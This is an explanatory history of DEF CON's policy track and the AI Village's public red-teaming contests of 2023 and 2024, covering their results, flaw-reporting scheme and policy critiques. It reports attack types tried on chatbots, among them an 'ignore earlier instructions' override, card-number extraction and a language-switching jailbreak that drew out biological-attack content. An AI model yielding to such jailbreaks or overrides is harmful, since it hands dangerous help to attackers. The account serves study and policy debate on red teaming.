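# Policy @ DEF CON and its sessions on AI security and red teaming, 2023 to 2026

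## What Policy @ DEF CON is and how it works

Policy @ DEF CON is the official public-policy track of DEF CON, a hacker convention held in Las Vegas each August. Government officials and security researchers meet there to discuss how laws and regulations deal with technology, and since 2023 the subjects have included AI. The convention's Policy Department, a team of volunteers, organises the track, which attendees also call the Policy Village.

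DEF CON uses the word "hackers" for people who take technology apart to learn what it can do that its makers never intended. Many do this for a living and with the owner's permission. Jeff Moss, known as The Dark Tangent, started the convention in the early 1990s. Its editions are numbered, with DEF CON 30 held in August 2022, DEF CON 31 in 2023 and DEF CON 34 in 2026. Tens of thousands of people attend, according to DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack*, a yearly report to policymakers.

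Much of the activity happens away from the main stages in "villages", which are volunteer-run areas with their own talks and contests. Each is devoted to one subject, such as cars, medical devices, aircraft, voting machines or AI. Villages plan their programmes separately from the convention's organisers, so a talk at DEF CON about AI regulation may have nothing to do with the Policy Department. Two other security conferences, Black Hat and BSides Las Vegas, take place in the same week, which regulars call Hacker Summer Camp.

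### Why officials and hackers wanted a standing place to meet

Government employees came to DEF CON from the start. In I Am The Cavalry's *DEF CON Safe Mode*, a 2020 interview, the security researcher Beau Woods said the organisers invited a woman who pursued cybercrime cases to the first event, where she promised the audience that she had not come to arrest anyone. (I Am The Cavalry is a volunteer group that works on computer security where human life depends on it.) Attendees also played "Spot the Fed", a game of picking out federal employees in the crowd. By 2005 there was a "Meet the Fed" panel with staff from the Defense Department, the tax and postal services, the FBI and the National Security Agency, according to Lin Wells's *"Meet the Fed" Memories from a Policy Goon*. Wells was a senior Pentagon official at the time and always wore a coat and tie, so apparently nobody bothered to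 pick him out in the game.

Contact of this kind did not give either side a way to work on rules together. In 2016, the Christian Science Monitor described a sizeable gap between hackers' technical solutions and policymakers' ability to turn them into anything broader. The proposed remedy was a panel in Washington after the August conferences, where the Atlantic Council, a think tank, would explain what had been found. The case for a track at the convention itself rests on timing. DEF CON's *Policy@DEFCON* (2022) says hackers should join the conversation before governments decide on policies.

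Hackers also have a personal stake, because two laws largely determine whether probing someone else's system counts as research or as an offence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking digital locks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still invites anyone with legal worries about a talk in Las Vegas to write to its staff for help (EFF, 2026).

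Officials find advice and contacts at DEF CON that are harder to find in Washington. Jen Ellis, who helped organise the 2023 track, wrote for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that they bring questions about policies they are drafting and look for people who will work with them later. Government employees have to complete a fair amount of paperwork to travel to Las Vegas, and Ellis took their willingness to do so as a sign of how much they want the advice. Woods warned that if technically literate people stay out of policy, people with less expertise and worse motives will take their place.

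### From guided visits to a full schedule

The track grew out of tours for politicians. Woods had started a programme called "D.C. to DEF CON" at the Atlantic Council to bring members of Congress to the convention. The Wilson Center, also in Washington, was doing much the same for congressional staff without knowing of Woods's work, and took about 15 of them in 2018. The two efforts began working together in 2019, according to *How to Join in on the Cybersecurity Policy Conversation at DEF CON* (Hand, 2019). They planned a main-stage panel for that August at which congressmen Jim Langevin and Ted Lieu would work through how Congress might react to a specific threat.

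Woods dates the policy group to a "brief, tentative conversation" in 2018. By 2019 it had a dedicated team of goons, DEF CON's name for the volunteers who run the event, and a handbook called the *Lost Policymaker's Guide*. In the registration form for the following year, DEF CON (2020) described the policy programme as being in its second year, which confirms 2019 as the first.

In 2020 the whole convention moved online because of the pandemic. The policy team offered officials a daily pocket schedule, invitations to roundtables, one-to-one virtual tours and help with Discord, the chat service that replaced conversations in the corridors. The team still mostly guided officials through the convention rather than running its own programme. Woods admitted that the official talks that year left policymakers "somewhat wanting" and directed them to the villages, where the head of the federal cybersecurity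 agency and a senior official of the Food and Drug Administration were due to speak.

In 2021, when DEF CON was hybrid, its policy sessions became more like a track. Woods, posting as beauwoods in the convention's forum thread *DEF CON Policy Department*, promised "onramps" for policymakers to understand hacking and for hackers to take part in policy. Daytime sessions were held on the top floor of Bally's hotel, with more policy talks on the main stage and in an evening lounge. The organisation was loose, and in DEF CON's forum thread one attendee asked why the health-policy discussion appeared twice in the schedule, while another could not work out how to register for a roundtable.

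DEF CON's published schedule for August 2022 lists 21 daytime policy sessions and seven evening lounges in two rooms over three days, plus short comic debates called "Chaotic Gavel Battles". *Policy @ DEF CON* (2026), an apparently unofficial site, gives higher totals of 28 roundtables and nine lounges, along with five main-stage talks. The two-room schedule does not support the first two figures, though the site may have counted events elsewhere in the building.

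In 2022, more people wanted to attend than the track's two small rooms could hold. *Policy hackers take Vegas* (Loomis, Shahwan Edwards and colleagues, 2022) includes Sarah Powazek's description of lines out of the door and many attendees who had never worked on policy before. Powazek helps to organise the track, but a think-tank visitor in the same article also mentions the queues. Another contributor called 2022 the first year in which DEF CON had a space only for policy. That seems inconsistent with the use of the top floor of Bally's the year before, so it is safer to say that 2022 was the first year with a programme on this scale.

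### The formats, and what each leaves behind

Main-stage panels reach the most people and leave the best record. In 2022, Moss and members of the Policy Department used one to explain the department's purpose, and the recording, DEF CON's *Policy Dept*, is in a public video archive. Officials can use these panels to announce or defend a policy, but researchers in the audience can do little more than listen and perhaps ask a question. Some talks from the policy rooms are also on the convention's YouTube channel, including Stephens and Kranz, *How Can We Encourage More Hackers To Engage With Policy Makers* (2023).

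Most of the work happens in roundtables. In DEF CON's 2022 session *Emerging Technical Cyber Policy Topics*, hackers and policymakers each brought problems that better tools alone would not solve, and they discussed which policy measure might help: an executive order, an act of Congress, an agency rule, or an industry agreement. Other sessions split into groups that drafted specific proposals. In one on elections, voting machine makers and election officials discussed trust with researchers who hack the machines. These sessions let officials test half-formed ideas on people who know how they would fail, and give researchers what may be their only hour of the year with somebody who can change a rule.

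Roundtables often set a condition for participants. DEF CON's *Right Hand, Meet Left Hand*, a 2022 session on how copyright, privacy and antitrust law affect security, was open to every attendee while seats lasted, but it was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

"Meet the Feds" reversed the old "Spot the Fed" game. In 2022 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director each had a session, in a setting that one participant called "pretty laid-back". The White House office returned on Sunday to run a workshop on cyber strategy.

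The evening lounges are even more private, since DEF CON describes them as completely off the record. The 2022 guests seem an unusual mix for a government-friendly event. They included Leonard Bailey of the US Justice Department and, on the next night, two members of DDoSecrets, a group that publishes leaked data.

The track added games later, though the idea predates it. In 2017, I Am The Cavalry and the Atlantic Council ran a simulation at BSides Las Vegas to find out how the country would respond to a widespread "cyber" crisis, according to InfoconDB's *IATC Cyber Crisis Simulation*. In 2022 a panel in the policy rooms discussed how to build such stories and war games for policymakers, and by 2025 the track was running its own global crisis simulation. Unlike a panel, a simulation makes players decide with poor information and face the consequences. The track also ran a badge challenge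 in 2024 and a policy "capture the flag" in 2025, a contest in which players solve puzzles for points. DEF CON told newcomers to the 2025 contest that they needed no equipment or specialist knowledge.

Privacy lets officials speak more freely, because nobody will quote them, and lets researchers describe a weakness without seeing it in the news the next day. It also makes the sessions' influence hard to verify. Outsiders learn only a lounge's title, time and guest names. An idea from a roundtable under the Chatham House Rule may have no named source, so nobody can trace it into a bill or regulation. Hand wrote that "a lot of good ideas" from the staffers' 2018 visit went into their work in Congress. She may well be right, but she named none of the ideas, so readers can't check.

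### Who runs it and who chooses the sessions

DEF CON's *Policy Village* (2024) calls the Policy Department's track "an official function, integrated across the conference", which distinguishes it from the ordinary villages despite the shared name. The department's volunteers have day jobs in think tanks, security firms and universities. One of them, Wells, served 13 years as a goon with the press team before moving to Policy.

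Anyone may propose a session. Before the 2023 convention, *Policy @ DEF CON 31 CFP briefing session* (beauwoods, 2023) invited prospective speakers to a half-hour online meeting about the call for papers (CFP), covering the available formats and the content the team wanted. For 2026, the forum moderator sleestak announced in *DEF CON 34 Calls for Content are OPEN!* that Policy again had its own call, separate from the one for main-stage talks. Neither notice gives the number of proposals rejected or identifies who makes the final choice.

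Policy @ DEF CON is easy to confuse with the AI Village, a technical community that dates from 2018 and has its own room. The village's 2026 programme had 34 research posters, live deepfake demonstrations and contests between automated attackers. It also had a main-stage panel on the right balance of rules for defenders and adversaries, which is a policy question, but the Policy Department did not host it. The track and the village sometimes share a room. In August 2023, the AI Village and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, hosted DEF CON's *Happy Hour* in the policy rooms.

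DEF CON Franklin and the University of Chicago publish the *Hackers' Almanack*, which explains the convention's most important findings to policymakers in plain language (UChicago Harris, 2026). Officials can read it without going to Las Vegas, whereas the Policy track depends on people attending.

### What they discussed before AI, and the words they used

AI did not appear in any session title on the 2022 schedule. Two sessions covered elections and two covered open-source software, the freely shared code inside most commercial products. Others dealt with ransomware, aviation, hospitals, the radio spectrum, hacking law and the disclosure of vulnerabilities across borders. The unofficial site lists a similar mix for 2021, including election security, ransomware, internet-connected household devices and the decriminalisation of hacking. DEF CON's announcement for 2025 listed "AI governance"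 first among the track's subjects.

The people who took up AI brought vocabulary from ordinary software, which a single bug can illustrate. Suppose a company sells booking software to hospitals, and a patient who changes one digit in the web address sees a stranger's medical record. The flaw that allows this is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A researcher who reports it privately to the company, and publishes only after the company has had time to repair it, is practising coordinated disclosure. If the company pays outsiders for valid reports, it runs a bug bounty. The bug gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared catalogue begun in 1999, so that every hospital with the same software can check whether it has the repair.

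Red teaming means attacking a system as a real adversary would. The hospital might hire a team to steal records by any route it can find, and the team might combine this bug with a guessed password and help from an unsuspecting receptionist. An evaluation is narrower and repeatable. For example, a script requests a thousand records it isn't authorized to see and counts how many it receives. Once the bug is properly fixed, the count is zero, and anyone can rerun the script to check.

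The 2022 session "Red Teaming the Open Source Software Supply Chain" still used "red teaming" in the security sense of looking for flaws that an attacker could exploit and developers could fix. In AI policy, the term often means any probing of a model for bad behaviour, with or without an attacker. If a chatbot invents a legal case in one conversation out of fifty, its maker has no faulty line of code to correct. Visitors to the AI Village tested chatbots in August 2023, with the White House's backing.

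## 2023: the White House-backed test of AI models and the policy sessions around it

The 2023 test grew out of a demonstration at DEF CON 30 the year before, where Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded the AI Village, set up two image generators. Visitors soon began trying to break them. The models drew hands with eight fingers, and Cattell put a thousand generated "surgeons" beside a thousand "nurses" to show the models' bias. One visitor repeated that comparison with a harmless request and got images unsuitable for children. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Cattell treats the incident as typical of the biggest risk with such systems, which is that they can do harm that nobody asked for.

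Cattell wanted to turn the demonstration into a contest, the Generative Red Team, later called GRT1. Beau Woods, who had already persuaded reluctant medical device makers to bring their products to DEF CON, shared all the notes from that effort. Cattell's team switched from images to text because disturbing images affect people more strongly. DEF CON's organisers wanted companies to agree to take part before they approved the contest, since getting models to produce hate speech would break the convention's code of conduct.

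OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People posted its failures online without warning the company, and the AI companies' lawyers and press officers assumed Cattell's volunteers would do the same. By the end of January 2023, the team had decided to cancel.

Austin Carson, a former congressional aide who ran SeedAI, a nonprofit that promotes wider access to AI, rescued the plan and promised Cattell to get the event done. They held a trial in March at the SXSW festival with 30 students from Houston Community College. There, Cattell met an official from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which liked the idea. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, took charge of designing the challenges.

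### The announcement and the eight suppliers

On 4 May 2023, the day Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies, the White House announced that leading developers would open their models to public evaluation at the AI Village. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), it promised that thousands of people would evaluate the models "thoroughly" against the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles from 2022, and a federal framework for managing AI risk. According to AI Village, the National Science Foundation's computing directorate and the Congressional AI Caucus also supported the event.

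In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a reporter asked whether the testing would continue as companies released new products. An unnamed senior official called the event "an important first step" but did not commit to anything further.

The companies joined on the condition that the contest hide which company had made which model and that the organisers wait six months before disclosing what players found. Even so, the White House had to persuade them, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

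Eight companies supplied models, according to Cattell's retrospective. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI did so from the start, and Cohere and Meta signed on later. The organisers' final press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), lists the same eight. Microsoft supplied no model but took part because of its experienced AI red team. Other published lists differ. The White House named seven companies in May, including Microsoft, and CyberScoop counted nine suppliers in August.

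### Fifty minutes at a laptop

The contest ran for two and a half days, and about 2,500 people queued on the first. Each player had 50 minutes at one of 156 Chromebooks provided by Google. Players used a testing platform from Scale AI, a firm that most of the suppliers already used to help train their models. They could choose from 21 challenges, shown in random order, some for beginners and some for experts.

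A player chatted with an unnamed model until it seemed to have failed, then submitted the conversation. Judges decided whether the conversation met the challenge and awarded points, which appeared on a leaderboard. At a second trial, at Howard University in July, Cattell had learned that one person could sort the submissions but several people had to decide the final grades, because judging some answers required cultural knowledge that a single judge lacked. The top three scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. The winner, a Stanford student, had 21 of 24 submissions accepted.

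The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list all 21 tasks. In some, players tried to make the model produce plain errors, such as a wrong sum, an invented mountain range or a US law that does not exist. In others, they tried to make it rank groups of people by worth, excuse human rights violations, or claim to be human or a licensed therapist. A few tasks looked more like traditional hacking, such as trying to extract a hidden credit card number or persuade the model to grant administrator rights at a fictitious company.

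According to the press release, the challenges reinforced all five principles of the Blueprint, but the slides match the challenges to only four. None of the tasks tests the fifth, which concerns access to a human alternative when an automated system fails.

Every contestant also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbade photographs of contest screens, according to Ralph Losey, who attended as press. In mattwein's *Post DEF CON 31 Thread* on the convention's forum, Losey complained that the New York Times had printed such a photograph. This is one attendee's account, and another forum member suggested that the newspaper may have had permission.

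The network caused more trouble than the players. On Friday morning, faulty logins used up registration codes before people had accounts. Scale's fix put email addresses and passwords into URLs, so they were recorded in the event's security logs and the team had to scrub them out. A therapist was on call in case a model's answers upset someone, but nobody asked for help.

### The results, and how far they go

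Humane Intelligence published its transparency report in April 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the executive summary, which says that 2,244 players held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them. The judges accepted 2,702 of those submissions.

Those totals have produced several "success rates". Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gives 15.5%, the accepted share of all conversations. The organisers' slides give 45.39% as the accepted share of submissions, but their own totals work out at 42.3%. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) puts the rate at about half. It also reports more than 1,000 submissions for each challenge, which cannot be right because the total would then be over 21,000.

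The rates by challenge below are more informative. They come from the transparency report, as reported in ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses*, and the conversation counts come from the slides.

| What the player tried to get | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 1,668 | 76% |
| An invented place | 1,069 | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number | 2,350 | over half |
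| Administrator rights | 1,378 | over half |
| False legal information | 435 | 45% |
| Unequal treatment through overcorrection for a minority | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that one group is worth less | 773 | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Players found it easy to get models to make false statements and much harder to get bigoted ones. The best-known trick, telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, failed in all 580 attempts. Models often accepted a mistaken assumption in a question and built further errors on it, which can happen even when the user isn't trying to attack the model. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what their users already believe. When users were aggressive, the models mostly matched their tone without escalating, and in a few cases calmed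 the exchange.

CyberScoop's reporter saw failures that would not appear in the table. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student at MIT, found that models stated false information as fact more readily in German than in English. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked about an early Oklahoma politician and got a flattering portrait that omitted his role in passing segregation laws. Moreno had gone to see what students would find if their teachers avoided the subject, a test that an engineer in San Francisco would probably not have thought of.

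These percentages show how often judges accepted players' submissions, not how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. For wrong calculations, judges agreed 76% of the time that the model had made a mistake. That doesn't mean chatbots got three-quarters of their sums wrong, because players submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. Conversations averaged more than nine messages, so a player could keep trying until an attempt succeeded, and the earlier failures weren't counted. The players were also volunteers competing for points.

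Competition also affects which risks a crowd tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, including this one, and found that crowds under time pressure stick to risks where success comes easily, so harder ones may go untested. The conversation counts fit this finding, since participants made twelve times as many attempts at the credit card challenge as at the overcorrection one, but they may simply have found stealing a card number more fun.

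The pooled figures also mix very different products. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra filters. Because the published data do not identify the supplier, outsiders cannot use them to tell which company did well or to check whether a company fixed the problems players found. Two of the report's five authors came from Google and Cohere, whose models were in the test. They described their analysis as independent and let the partner companies review the report before publication.

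The figures show that people with no special training could produce certain failures within an hour on models provided by leading companies. They also give a rough ranking of how hard those failures were to produce on the models of summer 2023. To track a failure rate over time, a regulator would need results from a fixed set of questions, run many times on a named model. AI Village later described GRT1 as a search for single examples of a model behaving poorly, and GRT1's 2024 successor moved towards proper evaluation.

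### The talks, and an editing session in the policy rooms

Two talks on DEF CON's programme explained the contest. Neither appears in AI Village's *DEFCON 31* schedule, so both were probably the convention's own sessions. In *Hack the Future*, Carson and Arati Prabhakar had 45 minutes to discuss why Congress and the White House supported AI red teaming. Prabhakar was President Biden's science adviser and the director of OSTP. After the talk, she spent an hour in the AI Village trying the challenges and talking to students. She told reporters that red teaming for AI differs from cybersecurity because it depends on how people interact with the technology.

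In their talk, *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, organisers Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury described AI as a component that behaves partly at random and is allowed a small number of mistakes, which changes how people should hunt for bugs, report them and get paid for them. A wrong answer from a chatbot may be a defect that needs fixing, or it may fall within the error rate its maker expects, and the contest couldn't solve that problem. According to the listing, there would also be observers from the White House, the European Union, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards.

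The AI Village hosted talks on red-teaming methods and a panel on bug bounties for AI. On Sunday morning Cattell gave a first report on the contest there.

Policy @ DEF CON's best-documented contribution on AI that year was a Friday happy hour with the Hacking Policy Council and the AI Village, held from 6.30 to 10 p.m. DEF CON advertised conversation about the red-team contest, government policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, and whether lying to an AI is a hacking crime, but conversations at such events are not usually recorded. Staff of Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, met officials from OSTP, the White House budget office and the Pentagon's AI office during the convention. Fuelle, Eisenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Hacker Mindset*, credited the Policy Village with bringing technologists and policymakers closer together, but they named no decision that resulted.

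A session on ordinary software had a more concrete result. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, brought a draft of its "Secure by Design" guidance, which urges technology makers to build security into their products instead of leaving customers to add it. Attendees worked on the text with CISA and others and suggested edits, according to mattwein's recap thread.

It is less clear what CISA did with the edits. The agency first issued the guidance in April 2023 and published an expanded version in October, two months after the convention. The recap does not list the changes that attendees proposed, so readers cannot tell which passages of the October version, if any, came from the session.

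### From the contest to an executive order

Within weeks of the event, in August 2023, Alan Mislove of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had helped with the design, wrote that it had shown how outside red teaming can identify new AI risks, including bias and threats to privacy. He noted that the organisers were still analysing the results, and said he hoped the event would help make continuous outside testing a norm.

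His claim about new risks is hard to reconcile with the contest's design, because the organisers had fixed all 21 kinds of failure in advance. A player might discover a new way to extract a card number, but had nowhere to report a danger the organisers had not anticipated. Friedler and colleagues made the same objection in a brief for the research institute Data & Society that October, and some players told them that such a contest did not count as red teaming.

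Friedler and colleagues argued more broadly that red teaming works when everyone can agree on what a failure looks like, as with a leaked card number, but works badly for something like fairness. The judges at DEF CON had this problem when a player got a model to rate doctors above other professions. Some thought the model had only recognised the social value of medicine. Chowdhury thought the answer did rank people by worth, because who gets to become a doctor is not random.

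The critics also warned against treating red teaming as a seal of approval. A test covers only what the testers try, and finding a flaw helps only if someone has the money and authority to fix it. They wanted red teaming to be used alongside external audits, studies of a system's likely effects, and government regulation. Some critics had close ties to the event, including Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a co-author of the brief, who worked for the AI Vulnerability Database, one of the contest's community partners.

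Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition covered discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) explains that the order directed developers of high-risk models to disclose their red-teaming results and told NIST to write rigorous guidelines. The broad definition resembles the one used at DEF CON, where a racist answer and a leaked credit card number both counted as flaws. This doesn't prove that DEF CON influenced the order, since AI companies had been red teaming their own models for years and had promised the White House that summer to do more of it.

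Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University thought the definition too vague for regulation because it did not specify which failures a test should catch, who should take part or how to report the findings. They argued that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but that offering it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

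The organisers defended the event mostly on other grounds. Cattell's stated aim was for more people to understand machine learning security. Carson argued that a small group of experts lacks the context of other people's lives, and the organisers had brought in 220 community college students and others from 18 states. Chowdhury welcomed the order's requirements but said that public exercises capture a wider range of perspectives than a professional red team. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that testing on this scale was something a company "just can't do internally".

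Some critics accepted much of this. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) called public participation perhaps the event's most significant success. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) also described public red teaming as a way to make people aware of how AI systems fail. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, the Data & Society study's other main observation was that red teaming can do more good while developers are still shaping a system than after they have built it.

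The educational argument for the event is good, but it doesn't answer the objection about safety. A student who watches a chatbot invent a law learns something useful, even if the contest was unrepresentative. But the results are of very little use to an official deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, especially when the companies' terms let them conceal which model failed. The event was better suited to the organisers' stated aims than to the thorough evaluation the White House promised.

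Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, ending its requirement that developers report red-teaming results to the government, but red teaming continued. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on a December 2024 workshop to argue that red teaming would remain fundamental whatever happened to policy. CSET also wrote in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* that testing methods had not kept pace with the models.

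## 2024: reporting flaws in AI models and protecting those who find them

At DEF CON 32 in August 2024, the AI Village ran a second Generative Red Team, GRT2. Everyone tested OLMo, a model that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had released for anyone to download. Players had to show that its documentation was wrong, a harder task than in 2023, when they scored whenever they got a chatbot to misbehave once.

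The organisers changed the task because a developer can dismiss a single bad answer as a fluke and because no data scientist would trust a model that was right 100% of the time, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*.

The organisers also wanted to try the software industry's bug-handling methods on failures that involve no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases in which lawyers filed briefs citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented. The lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered, though nobody had exploited a vulnerability. The organisers used the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Deciding whether a behaviour is a flaw therefore requires a written account of what the model is for.

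### How a flaw report worked

Players started from OLMo's model card. The organisers had left out details and included claims the model could not meet, to give players plenty to disprove. According to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET who took part, one claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. The card also presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, with a second model, WildGuard, filtering out harmful requests and answers.

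Players picked a claim to test or looked for something missing. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* suggested choosing a risky use, such as planning a scuba dive, and measuring when the model's advice was safe. Players could also check how the model treated groups not covered by the existing tests, such as the Māori.

Players then collected evidence by typing prompts into Crucible, a web interface from the security startup Dreadnode, or by automating the work with Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute. Most of the successful reports came through the web interface, which took less effort. Players wrote up their arguments and submitted them through Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform. The software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the failures.

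Staff from Ai2 and the nonprofit UL Research Institutes acted as the vendor, the company responsible for the model. For two days, they assessed whether each finding was important, whether the data supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. If they decided to change the model card, the player received a bounty. Players who disagreed with a rejection could appeal to independent experts. Volunteers also helped players improve weak reports and took their side in discussions with the panel.

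### Why thirty failures prove more than one

An invented example shows what the judges were after. Suppose a developer promises in a model card that at most 5% of answers to customers' questions will be wrong. A tester asks 200 representative questions and gets 30 wrong answers, a failure rate of 15%. Another 200 questions might give a slightly different figure, so the tester calculates a 95% confidence interval, using a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100:

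$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.05$$

The true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. Even the bottom of that range is twice the promised maximum of 5%, so the card is wrong. One bad answer would have proved very little, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 5% would get about ten of the 200 questions wrong.

This only works if the questions resemble the ones customers ask. Suppose all 200 were about the law, legal questions make up a tenth of real use, and the model gets 2% of everything else wrong. Its overall failure rate is then 3.3%, and the promise holds. The tester has still found that the model is unreliable on legal questions, which belongs on the card. Two hundred rewordings of one question would be worse evidence, because the formula assumes independent tests. A log of every prompt shows whether a tester left out correct answers, but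 not whether the questions were a fair sample.

Correct arithmetic doesn't settle every dispute. Shea-Blymyer asked whether a developer who promises that a model will refuse 95% of toxic questions should amend the model card if it refuses only 90% of those about left-handed people. AI Village expected such disputes and warned before the event that both sides could lie with statistics.

### What the players found

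Many players began with jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and submitted one successful example. The judges rejected most of these. They pointed out in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, an attacker needs only about 100 tries on average to find a failure.

They changed the rules after the first day. A report that led to a change in the model card now earned $500, ten times the original bounty, and a single valid prompt earned $50. The judges went back over the earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because players could mass-produce them.

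Shea-Blymyer's first report was also a jailbreak, which switched between languages and output formats to get the model to describe a biological attack that it had refused to discuss in plain English. After talking with an organiser, Shea-Blymyer decided to target the model card instead.

The card did not mention legal advice, so Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo about laws that do not exist. One was an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, and the model supplied a bill number and a summary for it. The judges liked the first eight prompts and asked for 20. With 12 more, the report won the prize for best single submission. The panel added a warning about professional advice to the card.

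The two reports illustrate the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw. The jailbreak is a vulnerability because somebody who wants dangerous instructions can use it to get past the filter. The invented law is a flaw that could mislead an honest user asking an ordinary question. Under GRT2's definition, a weakness in the filter could also count as a flaw if the player showed that the filter failed systematically.

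A security engineer who kept submitting single jailbreaks was annoyed when the panel rejected them, and again when the $50 payments stopped. After several talks with the judges, the engineer built broader cases, won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues think the small early payments kept the engineer participating.

The event drew 495 participants, who filed 200 reports. McGregor and colleagues do not give the number accepted, but they say the panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. They report that $7,400 of a possible $10,000 was paid in bounties. DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack* gives $7,850, paid to 48 people. Neither account explains the difference. By the Almanack's figures, about one participant in ten earned a bounty, and the security engineer received 30% of the money.

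The results partly reflect how the event was set up, which the organisers had done in three months. While judging, the panel discovered that WildGuard was running with a more permissive setting than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system instructed OLMo to refuse instead of returning a fixed refusal, and OLMo could still answer. Many reports therefore measured this particular combination of the two models. Ai2 had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation that players did not receive, so the winning report mainly exposed a gap in the event's card, rather than a danger unknown to Ai2.

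Changing the card also leaves the model unchanged. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake, but this is true only if lawyers read model cards. They suggest that developers could instead list the uses they support and treat all others as unsupported. That would be a big change for companies that market their models for almost any use.

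The judging would be hard to scale up. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. The panel had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous and whether a request would be harmless from a user with good intentions. It also had to consider that an image of a religious figure may be taboo in one country and celebrated in another. Two hundred reports on one model kept the panel busy for two days, and a popular commercial chatbot could attract far more.

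### "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit"

The Almanack's editors used that phrase as the heading of their chapter on GRT2. Most of the chapter is an essay by Sven Cattell, whose argument is more careful than the heading.

Cattell thinks the public cannot properly red-team a model until its maker has clearly stated what it is supposed to do. Model cards were meant to do this, but most do not. Their accompanying evaluations come largely from researchers interested in technical questions, so they miss much of what people use the models for. Even the largest companies lack the resources to write and maintain tests for every use. Governments respond by demanding that developers "red team" their models before release, but Cattell writes that in practice this means running evaluations and reporting the results, which will only find problems that somebody has already thought of.

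Cattell wants a permanent version of GRT2. Developers would document their models' intended uses and restrictions, and outsiders would report departures from them through disclosure programmes and bug bounties. The reports would contain statistical evidence in a standard format and add to the stock of tests. The scheme would follow the example of CVE, the shared catalogue of software bugs. Cattell also points to American rules for critical medical devices, which are vague about testing before sale but detailed about how makers must handle vulnerability reports.

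The editors add that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". They want developers to decide what a system should and should not do, design it accordingly and then test it, with red teaming as one of the tests. Their examples are CISA's Secure by Design campaign and the Food and Drug Administration's 48-page guidance on medical device security.

Design alone can't replace the search for unknown problems, though. Cattell agrees that red teaming looks for these problems, and says they are often the most critical. In GRT2, for example, players found jailbreaks that Ai2's safety programme had not accounted for. The editors' advice also suits a heart monitor better than a general-purpose chatbot, whose designers cannot list everything that people will ask it to do. The chapter's criticism is that governments and companies rely too much on red teaming, but an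 official who read only the heading might conclude that the practice is useless.

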